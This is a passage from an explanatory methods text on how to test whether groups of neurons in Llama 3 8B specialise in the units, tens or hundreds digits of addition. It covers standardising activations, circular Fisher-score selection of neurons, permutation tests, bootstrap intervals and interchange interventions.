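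Activations can still be informative after their dominant directions are removed. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues removed the two directions with the most variance and found that most of the information about a sentence's language was in the remaining directions. Measures that depend mainly on the dominant directions would miss this information.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by how well the resulting similarities between word vectors matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best, improving the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions had such high variance that they still dominated the similarities. All-but-the-top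 also did poorly in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

Word similarity is a different task from addition, and these models are old, so the ranking may not carry over. Standardising is still a sensible default for neuron groups, because it deals with both problems and keeps every neuron that varies. The original activations should appear next to the standardised ones, since a difference between the two results is itself informative. To find its source, a researcher can calculate how much each neuron contributes to the gap:

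g_i = average of a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) over same-subtask pairs − the same average over random pairs

These contributions add up to the gap. If five neurons out of several thousand account for most of it, the result applies to those five, not to the group.

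## Choosing the neurons without settling the result in advance

The similarity gap depends on which neurons are in the activation vector. Baeumel and colleagues measured it only in neurons that already distinguished the subtasks well. This selection makes a positive gap almost unavoidable, and the threshold largely determines its size.

### The Fisher score

Baeumel and colleagues ranked neurons by their Fisher score, a standard statistic for finding measurements that separate labelled classes. For one neuron and one digit position, it is

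F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

The sums run over the subtasks c. Here n_c is the number of prompts with subtask c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and μ is its mean activation over all prompts. The numerator measures how much the neuron's mean activation varies between subtasks, and the denominator measures how much its activation varies among prompts with the same subtask.

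For example, suppose a neuron's activation averages 4 on half of the subtasks and 2 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 within each subtask. The variance between subtasks and the variance within them are both 1, so F = 1. The subtask therefore explains F/(1 + F) = 1/2 of the neuron's variance.

Each class is an ordered pair of digits, but a neuron doesn't have to distinguish all the pairs to score highly. A neuron that was always 1 for even answers and 0 for odd ones would have an infinite Fisher score at the units position, even though it would separate the 55 units subtasks into only two sets.

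Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds, from 0.4 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. For each digit position, they kept the threshold that worked best when they replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from another prompt. When the prompts differed in the second operand, the best thresholds were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds, and the similarity table uses these values. When the prompts differed in the first operand, the best were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. A footnote gives 0.5 for the units and 0.6 for the tens, but this is probably an error because neither set of interventions supports it.

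Choosing the threshold by intervention determines how many neurons enter the group, but the Fisher score still ranks them. The choice therefore doesn't make the score a causal measure.

### Large groups and loose thresholds

The groups are large. Baeumel and colleagues report that on average 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to a digit-specific group, apparently counting all three groups together. That would be about 8,600 neurons per layer, or 2,900 per group if the groups didn't overlap. The percentage comes with the footnote that swaps two thresholds, so it is unclear which ones it is based on.

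Baeumel and colleagues describe scores from 0.1 to 1.0 as weak to moderate, and all three final thresholds are in this range. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to all three columns and adds up their effects. Each column explains a third of its variance, so its Fisher score is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 at every position. This neuron reaches the threshold for the tens group even though it responds no more to the tens than to the other columns. A neuron can also enter the tens group while responding more to the hundreds. If the tens explain 35% of its variance and the hundreds 60%, its scores are 0.54 and 1.5, so it belongs to both groups.

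One remedy is to assign each neuron to the position where it scores highest and leave out neurons whose two best scores are close. The groups then can't overlap, so their lack of overlap can't be counted as a finding.

Even without this rule, strict thresholds leave little room for overlap. In sums without carries, the three columns vary independently, so the shares of a neuron's variance that they explain can't add up to more than 1. At a threshold of 1.0, a neuron could belong to two groups only if each of two columns explained half of its variance, leaving nothing for the third column or for combinations of columns. At 0.7, the two columns together would have to explain at least 82%. Baeumel and colleagues found an overlap of less than 2% at thresholds of 0.7 and above. They took this as a first sign that the model processes digits separately, but at least some of the separation follows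 from how the score is defined.

### How the threshold fixes the gap

The corrected similarity of a group is the average share of variance that the subtask explains, weighted by each neuron's variance. If every neuron in the group has a Fisher score of at least t, the subtask explains at least t/(1 + t) of each neuron's variance. The weighted average can't be lower than that, whatever the weights:

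corrected similarity ≥ t/(1 + t)

Baeumel and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their definition of the score. It gives a minimum of 0.375 for the units group, 0.33 for the tens and 0.47 for the hundreds, provided the similarities come from the prompts used for selection and the activation vectors have similar lengths.

These minimums are slightly too high because a subtask's mean activation also reflects each prompt's similarity to itself, which the average over pairs leaves out. With K subtasks and N prompts, a share ρ of the variance is corrected to (ρ − q)/(1 − q), where q = (K − 1)/(N − 1). For 1,000 prompts, this lowers the minimums to 0.34, 0.30 and 0.45.

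| Neuron group | Threshold t | t/(1 + t) | Adjusted minimum | Corrected similarity, average of layers 15–23 | Corrected similarity, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Tens | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Hundreds | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

In layers 15 to 23, all 27 corrected similarities are between 0.03 and 0.11 above the adjusted minimum, so the threshold explains most of their size. In the tens neurons of layer 17, for example, random pairs have an average similarity of 0.59. With the adjusted minimum of 0.30, selection alone would produce a gap of about 0.30 × (1 − 0.59) = 0.12, compared with the published 0.14.

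The threshold also explains most of the differences between the groups. The hundreds neurons have an average corrected similarity 0.12 higher than the units neurons, but their minimum is also 0.11 higher. If the researchers had used the same threshold for both groups, the hundreds neurons might have had little or no advantage.

In layer 24, however, all three values are below t/(1 + t). After the adjustment, the units value of 0.36 is above its minimum of 0.34. The tens value of 0.29 is close enough to its adjusted minimum that rounding in the published averages could explain the difference. But the hundreds value of 0.30 is too far below its adjusted minimum of 0.45 for rounding to explain.

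One possible explanation is that the activation vectors differ in length. Suppose all the neurons in a group are ten times as active for 4+5 as for 1+1, in the same proportions. Their Fisher scores would be high, but the gap would be zero because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. In the hundreds group, neurons that are strongly active only for answers from 900 to 999 could have a similar effect. Comparing the average vector length for each subtask would show whether this happens in layer 24.

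The other 27 values are all just above the minimum calculated for activations, which is evidence that the table shows the activations of the selected neurons. It could instead show the neurons' contributions to the residual stream. The minimum wouldn't apply to these, because some contributions can cancel out when added, but the close match would then be a coincidence.

### Selecting on chance differences

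In neuroscience, using the same data to select measurements and to test them is called double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) looked for it in all the functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 42% contained at least one such analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell.

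To show how much damage it can do, they used scans of people who judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scanning runs together to select small volumes of brain tissue that responded differently to any two conditions. They then split the runs into odd and even and tried to identify the object's category and the person's task by correlating patterns between the halves, much as Haxby and colleagues had done. They identified each correctly more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

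When Kriegeskorte and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers, the results were just as good. The selection had picked out volumes whose random values happened to differ between conditions in the same way in both halves. After they selected the volumes using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the category fell only to about 75% and remained significant.

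A language model's activations have no measurement noise, but chance still enters through the sample of prompts. If prompts with 4+5 in the units place happened to have unusually large answers, a neuron that tracks the size of the answer would seem to respond to 4+5. The expected Fisher score of a neuron unrelated to the subtask is about

(K − 1)/(N − K)

This is 54/945, or about 0.06, for the units and tens, and 35/964, or about 0.04, for the hundreds. If activations were normally distributed, the highest score among 143,360 such neurons, the number in ten layers, would be only about 0.12. The lowest threshold that Baeumel and colleagues tried was 0.4, so their groups are very unlikely to be due to chance.

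Selection still favours neurons whose scores are somewhat too high by chance. Selecting neurons on one half of the prompts and measuring the gap on the other half solves this. With 1,000 prompts, the split would probably lower the corrected similarities by less than 0.02, because each subtask occurs in many prompts. The problem is much worse in a small dataset. With only two prompts for each units subtask, or 110 in total, an unrelated neuron would have an expected score of 54/55, or about 0.98, which is higher than any of the three final thresholds.

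A permutation test on shuffled subtask labels needs a similar precaution, which is to repeat the neuron selection after every shuffle. Otherwise, the test evaluates the shuffled labels on neurons that were selected using the real ones.

### Selecting on the result itself

New data can't remove the more serious circularity. Suppose a researcher picks everyone taller than 1.90 metres from a crowd and reports that they are taller than average. Measuring them again would correct errors in the first measurement, but the conclusion would still follow from how they were picked. In the same way, neurons that really do distinguish units subtasks will produce a real gap on any new set of prompts, but the selection had already established that they distinguish those subtasks.

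In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) draws a related distinction between circular analyses of noise, which produce findings that don't replicate, and circular analyses of knowledge, which present something already known as a new discovery. He estimates that the second problem affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade. He recommends testing a proposed discovery against a model that includes everything important already known, rather than a weak alternative that nobody has reason to believe.

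Random pairs are a weak baseline for selected neurons because they show the similarity to expect if the neurons don't respond to the subtask, and the researcher has already excluded such neurons. A better baseline is the corrected similarity implied by the neurons' Fisher scores. The minimum above is a conservative estimate of this value, since many neurons presumably score well above the threshold. A researcher with access to the activations can calculate the value exactly from each neuron's score and variance. If the gap only matches this value, it provides no information beyond the Fisher scores.

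Thousands of neurons in Llama 3 8B score above 0.5, whereas chance would give scores around 0.06. This is strong evidence that the neurons contain information about the digits. But the evidence comes from the number of neurons that pass the threshold. The similarity table mostly repeats it in another form, so it adds less support for digit-specific processing than Baeumel and colleagues suggest.

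### Using all neurons or random sets

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to measure the gap in all 14,336 neurons of a layer. This also makes the three digit positions comparable, because each is measured on the same neurons, against the same random-pair average and without a threshold. Baeumel and colleagues don't report this measurement.

Measuring similarity across all neurons can hide a small specialised group. Suppose only 500 neurons handle the units digit, the units subtask explains half of their variance, and all neurons in the layer have equal variance. The corrected similarity for the whole layer of 14,336 neurons would be 0.5 × 500/14,336, or about 0.02. A small value is therefore compatible with a specialised group, but it rules out the claim that most of the layer responds mainly to the units digit.

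Researchers can also compare the selected group with random sets of the same number of neurons. If they selected the group by Fisher score for the same subtask, its corrected similarity will almost certainly be higher than theirs, so this comparison alone shows little. Random sets are more useful when the selection and the test use different criteria. They should match the selected neurons in variance as well as number, since neurons that vary a lot have more influence on the cosine.

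Random sets would also help interpret the high accuracy of the classifiers that Baeumel and colleagues trained on the selected neurons alone. If the information is spread over the whole layer, classifiers trained on a few thousand random neurons might be just as accurate. The high accuracy would then show that the layer encodes the information redundantly, not that the selected neurons have a special role.

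### Measuring every group at every digit position

The published table leaves out six combinations of neuron group and digit position. These combinations are a better test of whether the groups are separate, because selecting neurons for one position doesn't determine their gaps at the others. A researcher can run this test by measuring each group three times, once on pairs that share each subtask, which gives nine values.

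In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a similar design for image and language models. In one task, a network had to find the odd one out among four images. Three showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They searched each trained network for a part that could detect whether one shape was inside the other, then tested that part both on problems that depended on being inside and on problems that depended on touching. They took only a difference between the two results as evidence that the part was specific to one condition.

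For layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, the corrected similarities known so far are these:

| Neuron group | Pairs share units | Pairs share tens | Pairs share hundreds | Variation left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.41 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.59 |
| Tens | Not reported | 0.34 | Not reported | 0.66 |
| Hundreds | Not reported | Not reported | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The published values constrain the missing ones. If each column acted separately, the two missing values in the units row would add up to the remaining 0.59, so at least one would be about 0.3 or more. Both can be close to zero only if the neurons respond to combinations, such as a 7 in the units place together with a 4 in the tens.

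Low values outside the diagonal also depend partly on the selection. Neurons chosen for responding strongly to the units column have less variance left for the other columns. To measure how much of the pattern this creates, a researcher can standardise all the neurons in a layer and mix them with a random rotation. The mixed entries contain the same information about the digits, but each one blends many neurons. The researcher then selects the same number of mixed entries by Fisher score and measures the nine values again. If the diagonal stands out just as clearly, the pattern is not evidence that the model organises its neurons into groups.

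### Selecting on one task and testing on another

A gap is also more informative if researchers select the neurons on a different task. For instance, they could choose units neurons by their Fisher scores in subtraction and measure the gap in addition. The selection doesn't guarantee that neurons that separate 7−1 from 8−2 will also separate 7+1 from 8+2. A gap in addition would therefore be evidence of a shared response to digits, though not necessarily of a shared calculation.

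For a test within addition, the researchers can select neurons using half of the 55 units subtasks and measure the gap on the other half. A neuron that responds only to 4+5 may be selected if 4+5 is in the first half, but it won't contribute to the gap in the second. Splitting the subtasks this way favours neurons that respond to some general property of the units column. That property can still be as simple as whether the answer is even, so the researchers still need the matched pairs for the result digit and its parity.

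Baeumel and colleagues found little overlap between the highest-scoring neurons for addition and subtraction, which suggests that selecting neurons on one operation and testing them on the other might produce only a small gap. But the published overlaps are hard to interpret because they often don't grow as the lists get longer. For the tens neurons of layer 16, the addition and subtraction lists share four neurons whether each list contains the top 50 or the top 1,000. In 25 of the 30 combinations of layer and digit position, extending the lists from 500 to 1,000 neurons adds no shared neurons.

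Two unrelated rankings of 14,336 neurons would share about 17 neurons in their top 500 and 70 in their top 1,000. The most likely explanation is that at least one list in each of these 25 cases had fewer than 500 neurons, perhaps because it included only those above a threshold. Dividing by 1,000 then makes the overlap look smaller than it is, and some of the figures for the top 100 may have the same problem. A replication should rank every neuron for both operations before comparing the lists.

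### Selecting by causal effect

Neurons can also be selected by how much they affect the answer. A researcher could set each neuron's activation to its average over all prompts, record how much the probability of the correct answer falls, and keep the neurons with the largest effect. Han and colleagues also selected neurons by their contribution to performance before comparing tasks. Baeumel and colleagues mention that gradient-based methods, which estimate such effects without changing the neurons one by one, might find more precise groups.

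Causal selection doesn't require prompts with the same subtask to have similar activations. A neuron may affect the answer because it responds to the hundreds or to the whole sum, in which case the units gap may be small. A positive result is informative because the test can fail in this way.

However, the criterion shouldn't refer to the digit under study. If researchers keep the neurons whose replacement changes the units digit of the answer, those neurons will tend to differ between prompts with different units digits, so the selection again partly determines the gap. It is better to select neurons by their effect on the whole answer and then measure the gap for all three digit positions. The effects of single neurons can also be misleading when several neurons do the same job, because removing one may change very little.

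### Repeating the procedure on an untrained network

Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights shows what selection can find in a model that has learned nothing. Lepori and colleagues included this control. They adjusted a mask, which switched individual weights on or off, until the weights left on could solve one part of the task. So many combinations were possible that they found parts of random networks that could detect the intended condition but not the other one.

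For ResNet50, an image-recognition network, the parts found in trained networks were not significantly more specific than those found in random ones in any of the six cases. With only three trained networks per task, the test could easily have missed a difference. For BERT-Small, a small language model, the difference was significant in three of four cases.

Removing the parts distinguished trained networks from random ones more clearly. In many of the trained networks, removing them damaged performance on the intended condition more than on the other. In the random ResNet50 networks, performance fell to chance on both conditions, and in the random BERT-Small networks, the damage was often greater on the other condition. But three of the six ResNet50 results from trained networks did not differ significantly from the random ones.

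Selecting neurons by Fisher score is much less flexible than adjusting millions of weights, so it is less likely to find apparent specialists in a random network. The difficulty of beating this control also depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. In an untrained Llama 3 8B, the tokens 154 and 137 have unrelated random encodings, so the neurons' input doesn't show that both numbers begin with 1. Hardly any neurons should pass the threshold, and a trained model will easily beat the control.

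In an untrained Gemma 2 9B, the random attention blocks may pass information about shared digit tokens to the equals sign, so neurons there can produce a gap in activation similarity without training. The untrained control shows how much of this model's gap could come from shared tokens alone.

A more demanding version for Llama 3 8B keeps the trained token encodings and randomises all the layers. The encodings may already make 154 and 137 similar because they share a digit, but the random layers can't have learned to add. The researcher should select the same number of neurons in both models, since a fixed threshold might leave too few in the randomised one, and measure the corrected similarity in each on prompts not used for selection. If it is higher in the trained model, the difference reflects what the layers have learned, although they may be responding to the size of the numbers rather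 than to the subtask.

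## Testing whether the gap is larger than chance

A dataset of 1,000 addition prompts contains about 9,100 pairs that share a units subtask. These pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in about 18 of them. If one prompt activates the neurons in an unusual way, it lowers the similarity of all 18 pairs.

The pairs also constrain one another. If prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.62, because the angle between them can't exceed the sum of the other two angles, which are about 26 degrees each.

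Standard formulas for uncertainty assume independent observations. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) points out that measures based on pairs violate this assumption. The paper is about representational similarity analysis, in which neuroscientists record how differently a brain or model responds to every pair of stimuli and then compare the resulting tables. The statistical methods for this analysis also suit the similarity gap, with prompts in place of stimuli.

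### Spread and uncertainty in the published table

For the units neurons in layer 15, Baeumel and colleagues report a random-pair similarity of 0.72 ± 0.08, where 0.08 is the standard deviation across individual pairs. The standard error, which describes how much the average would vary from sample to sample, would be 0.08/√5000, or about 0.001, if the 5,000 pairs were independent. It is probably somewhat larger because each prompt appears in about ten pairs.

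Mistaking the standard deviation for the standard error can make a reliable gap look like noise. In the hundreds neurons of layer 24, the gap is 0.21, and the standard error of the random-pair average is at most about 0.01. A reader who mistook the standard deviation, 0.27, for the standard error would conclude that the gap might well be zero.

Same-subtask and random pairs can overlap considerably even when their average similarities differ by many standard errors. For the units neurons in layer 15, the same-subtask average of 0.84 is more than 100 standard errors above the random-pair average of 0.72. But if the similarities follow a normal distribution, about 7% of random pairs are more similar than 0.84. For the hundreds neurons in layer 24, about 22% of random pairs are more similar than the average same-subtask pair.

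### Shuffling the subtask labels

A permutation test shows how large the gap would be if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. For the units subtask it works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts once and store the results in a table.
2. Average the similarity of all pairs with the same label.
3. Shuffle the labels across prompts, so that 154+635 might receive the label 7+1 instead of 4+5. The activations and the number of prompts per label stay the same.
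4. Average the similarity of all pairs that now have the same label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for example 9,999 times, and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling the labels doesn't change the random-pair average, so that average doesn't need recomputing. The gap and the same-label average therefore have the same p-value.

The test should shuffle the subtask labels of prompts, not the "same" and "random" labels of pairs. Suppose there are six prompts, two for each of three subtasks, and the three same-subtask pairs are the most similar of all 15 pairs. There are 455 ways to choose three pairs out of 15, so shuffling pair labels would give a p-value of 1/455, or 0.002. But there are only 15 ways to divide six prompts into three pairs, so the correct p-value is 1/15, or 0.07. With 1,000 prompts and equally common subtasks, the two methods would give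 much closer results, but only shuffling prompt labels is valid in general.

In 1967, Nathan Mantel published a test for comparing two such tables. The standard description for neural data is in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), which calls the test stimulus-label randomisation. The paper sets the minimum at seven stimuli, because six can be ordered in only 720 ways, but its software requires at least 20. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used the same principle to compare tables of similarities between monkey neurons, reordering the rows and columns of one table together 10,000 times.

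### Why the p-value can't be zero

If b of m shuffles produce an average at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the real labelling counts as one of the possible labellings. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real average is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 averages. With 9,999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof and the conditions under which the formula is exact. When the same shuffle can come up twice, the formula slightly overstates the p-value, but the difference is negligible with 1,000 prompts.

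*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/m instead can cause serious errors when there are many tests. In its example, if researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. Multiple-testing corrections can't remove these false positives, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. A researcher who tested all 143,360 neurons in ten layers of Llama 3 8B this way could expect about 143 such false positives.

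When a shuffle test gives its lowest possible p-value, that value depends on the number of shuffles, not on the strength of the effect. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in language models' internal states that many tasks share. One of their tests gives p = 0.0196 for four models in one table and at most 0.005 for the same models in another, although the number of shared directions is nearly identical. These values are 1/51 and 1/201, the lowest possible with 50 and 200 repetitions. In the second table, Shao and colleagues rightly describe such values as upper bounds.

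### Which null hypothesis each version tests

This kind of test takes as its null hypothesis that, if there is no real relationship, the observed pairing of the data is statistically indistinguishable from a random one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states this assumption for comparisons between the representations of different models. For addition, rejecting the null hypothesis is only weak evidence that neurons encode the shared subtask, because any confound that accompanies the subtask also makes the observed pairing differ from a random one. Three changes to the procedure make the test stricter or adapt it to a more complicated design.

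| Version | Procedure | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Shuffle labels across all prompts | The activations are unrelated to the subtask |
| Matched | Shuffle labels only among prompts with the same value of a confound | Among such prompts, the activations are unrelated to the subtask |
| Repeated selection | Shuffle labels, then select the neurons again | No candidate neuron is related to the subtask, so selection finds only chance differences |
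| Maximum over layers | Use the same shuffled labels in every layer and keep the largest gap | The activations are unrelated to the subtask in every layer tested |

For the matched version, a researcher could group prompts by the hundreds digit of the answer and shuffle the subtask labels only within each group. For example, prompts with answers in the 700s can have the hundreds subtasks 1+6, 2+5, 3+4, 4+3, 5+2 or 6+1. If the neurons respond only to the result digit, the gap will stay about the same after shuffling. Prompts with answers in the 200s contribute nothing to the test, because their only possible subtask is 1+1. Narrower ranges of answers would control for numerical size more strictly, as long as each range contains several subtasks.

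If each shuffle selects neurons again, the researcher should fix the number of neurons, not the Fisher-score threshold. With shuffled labels, almost no neuron would reach the threshold of 0.6 for the units, so the group would be empty. Selecting the 2,900 highest-scoring of the 14,336 neurons in each shuffle would produce an average gap of about 0.004 at a baseline of 0.72. This is small compared with the published 0.12, but a researcher who didn't repeat the selection would wrongly expect a gap of zero. Repeating the selection still doesn't remove the circularity of choosing neurons because they distinguish the subtasks.

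Shao and colleagues show why repeating the selection can matter. In one test, they scrambled the activations and searched for shared directions again. When they lowered the threshold for calling a direction shared, 24% of the candidates in Llama 3.1 8B and 21% in Falcon 7B qualified in the unscrambled data, up from before. However, the p-value was 1.0 for both models, so the search always found at least as many shared directions in the scrambled data.

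A researcher who looks for a gap in many places needs to take the maximum over layers, because thirty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 79% of the time. The thirty gaps from ten layers and three neuron groups are not independent, but using the same shuffled labels for all of them preserves their dependence. The researcher then compares each real gap with the distribution of the largest gap from each shuffle. It is best to first divide every gap by the standard deviation of the shuffled gaps in its layer, so that the noisiest layer doesn't determine the maximum.

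*Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) applied the same idea to points in time. It grouped neighbouring time points that showed a noticeable effect into clusters, then compared each cluster with the largest cluster from each of 1,000 permutations.

A label shuffle can't test whether one gap is larger than another, for example whether the gap is larger in the units neurons than in the tens neurons. Shuffling simulates the case where both gaps are zero, but the null hypothesis here is that they are equal. Nili and colleagues make this point about comparing two models of the same brain region. To compare two gaps, we need a confidence interval for the difference between them.

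### Resampling prompts for a confidence interval

The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the existing data to estimate how much a result would vary with new data. The researcher draws prompts with replacement, taking as many from each subtask as it originally had, and recomputes the gap from all the resulting pairs. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval.

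Resampling pairs instead of prompts would make the interval too narrow, because pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. Suppose we compute a gap for each prompt, using only the pairs that contain it, and these gaps have a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard error of the overall gap is then about 2 × 0.04/√1000 = 0.0025. Treating 9,100 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.08 as independent would give 0.0008, about a third of that.

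The bootstrap draws prompts with replacement, so it can select the same prompt twice. A prompt has a similarity of 1 with its own copy, and these self-pairs have to be left out because they inflate the gap. With 18 prompts per subtask, they would make up about 1 in 18 same-subtask pairs but only 1 in 1,000 random pairs. Neurons with a baseline of 0.72 and no gap would then appear to have a gap of 0.015. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* shows a similar error in simulations, where including each item's comparison with itself produced convincing correlations between unrelated datasets. Schütt and colleagues exclude self-pairs, and in their simulations the bootstrap then estimates the variability well. Nili and colleagues warn that basic bootstrap tests are slightly optimistic.

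If the procedure selects neurons on one half of the prompts and measures the gap on the other, the prompts should be split before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same prompt can end up in both halves. The selection should also be repeated in every bootstrap sample, as Schütt and colleagues do when they refit their models.

A study of several language models might aim to generalise to other models as well as other prompts. Resampling both at once exaggerates the uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues showed this for people and stimuli, where the simple procedure counts the variance from measurement noise three times. They correct the estimate by combining it with the variances from resampling each factor alone:

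corrected variance = 2(V_people + V_stimuli) − V_both

For language models, the noise term would be the differences in how particular models respond to particular prompts. But with only three or four models, any estimate of the variation between them is very rough, so it is better to report a separate interval for each model.

### Averaging by subtask

Common subtasks can dominate an average over pairs, so the average may reveal very little about rarer ones. For example, 40 prompts with one subtask form 780 pairs, while 10 prompts with another form only 45. If the average similarities are 0.90 for the first subtask and 0.60 for the second, the average over all pairs is 0.88, but the average of the two subtask averages is 0.75.

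A researcher who wants every subtask to count equally should average within each subtask and then across subtasks. The baseline needs the same weighting, which means choosing two subtasks at random and then a prompt from each. The permutation test and the bootstrap should use this weighted gap too. The separate gaps for the 55 units are also worth showing.

### Effect sizes

With enough prompts, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant, so the p-value doesn't show whether the gap is large. The table compares four measures of the gap's size for the published similarities.

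| Neurons and layer | Gap | Gap in random-pair standard deviations | Corrected similarity | Estimated chance that a same-subtask pair is more similar than a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units, layer 15 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 86% |
| Units, layer 24 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 87% |
| Hundreds, layer 15 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 86% |
| Hundreds, layer 24 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 71% |

In the hundreds neurons, the gap grows between layers 15 and 24 while the other three measures fall sharply. Corrected similarity is more suitable for comparing layers than the gap divided by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation depends on how many independent ways the activations can vary. If they vary in many ways, random pairs have nearly equal similarities, and a small gap can amount to several standard deviations. Corrected similarity doesn't have this problem.

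The easiest measure to understand is the chance that a same-subtask pair is more similar than a random pair. It is 50% when the subtask makes no difference and 100% when every same-subtask pair is more similar than every random pair. Ecologists rescale it to run from −1 to 1 in a test called analysis of similarities.

The percentages in the table were calculated by assuming that similarities are normally distributed. They also rely on the assumption that both kinds of pairs have the same standard deviation, because no figure has been published for same-subtask pairs. For the units neurons in layer 15, the chance that a same-subtask pair is more similar than a random pair would be 93% if all same-subtask pairs had the same similarity, but 75% if they varied twice as much as random pairs. A researcher with access to the activations can avoid these assumptions by counting how often the same-subtask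 pair is more similar.

The most useful report contains both averages, the corrected similarity and this percentage, each with a confidence interval from resampling prompts.

### Comparing whole tasks in DecodeShare

Researchers can make the same comparison with whole tasks instead of prompts, but they usually have far fewer tasks. Shao and colleagues took eight question-answering benchmarks, two each for mathematics, common sense, reasoning and science. For each pair, they measured the fraction of the main directions in the model's internal states that both benchmarks used to a noticeable degree. They then compared pairs from the same category with pairs from different categories.

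| Category | Same-category pair | Mixed-category pairs (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.071 | 0.046 ± 0.007 |
| Common sense | 0.043 | 0.048 ± 0.007 |
| Reasoning | 0.043 | 0.046 ± 0.006 |
| Science | 0.045 | 0.048 ± 0.007 |

Only the mathematics pair shares more than the mixed pairs. Shao and colleagues conclude that mathematical tasks may reuse more of the same structure, but that belonging to the same category doesn't generally increase sharing.

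The evidence for mathematics is weaker than its difference of about 3.5 standard deviations suggests, because each category contains only one pair of benchmarks. In a permutation test that shuffles the category labels across the eight benchmarks, the two mathematics benchmarks end up in the same category one time in seven. If the test uses the largest value in any category, the p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/7, or 0.14. If the researchers had chosen mathematics in advance, the minimum would be 1/28, or 0.04, because eight benchmarks form 28 pairs.

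The size of the difference also depends on the measure. The mathematics pair has 157 shared directions, which is 28% or 2.4 standard deviations above the average of 123 for mixed pairs. The shared fraction of main directions is 53% higher because the mathematics pair also has fewer main directions in total. More mathematics benchmarks would be needed to tell whether the result applies to mathematics in general or just to these two.

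## Checking whether the model uses what the neurons share

A similarity gap doesn't show whether the model uses what the neurons encode. Researchers can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces the activations of a group of neurons with their activations from a run on another input.

For a small change, the effect on the output is roughly

effect ≈ Σ g_i (a′_i − a_i)

Here a_i is neuron i's activation on the original input, a′_i is its activation on the other input, and g_i is how strongly the output depends on that neuron. Similarity depends only on the activations, so a group can show a large similarity gap between same-subtask and random pairs even if every g_i is zero and replacing its activations doesn't change the output. If a′ and a are almost equal, the replacement changes the output very little, even if the output depends strongly on the neurons.

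### Replacing the units activations

Baeumel and colleagues illustrate the method with two additions, a base (347+231 = 578) and a source (261+512 = 773).

1. Run the model on the source and store the activations of the units neurons at the equals sign, in layers 15 to 24.
2. Run the model on the base, but give the units neurons in these layers their stored activations.
3. Read the answer.

If the units neurons determine only the units digit, the model should keep the 57 of 578 and take the 3 of 773, giving 573. Llama 3 8B produced this answer.

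The example is weaker than it looks because both sums have a 7 in the tens place, so a group that also controlled the tens digit would have produced 573 too. The main experiments avoid this problem by using 200 pairs of prompts that share one operand and differ in every digit of the other, so the two answers also differ in every digit. With 347+231 = 578 as the base and 347+512 = 859 as the source, replacing the units activations should give 579, replacing the tens activations 558, and replacing the hundreds activations 878.

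When the second operand varied, replacing the activations of the units neurons changed the model's answer from the base result to the intended one in 51% of cases, compared with 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. On average, replacing the hundreds activations raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%.

Baeumel and colleagues also report how the probability changed for each of the eight answers that take every digit from either the base or the source. Adding up the changes for answers with the source's digit in a given place shows how much each group influences that digit. The table gives these total increases in percentage points. The last column gives the probability that went to answers outside the eight combinations.

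| Neurons replaced | Source's units digit | Source's tens digit | Source's hundreds digit | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 47 | 15 | 7 | 30 |
| Tens | 2 | 29 | 7 | 26 |
| Hundreds | 1 | 6 | 52 | 25 |

Each group mainly affects its own digit, which is much better evidence for separate groups than the published similarities. But the separation is incomplete, since replacing the units neurons' activations also raised the probability of the source's tens digit by 15 points, about a third of the effect on the units digit. The similarities had already suggested that the units neurons respond to the other columns, and this result suggests that the model uses some of that response.

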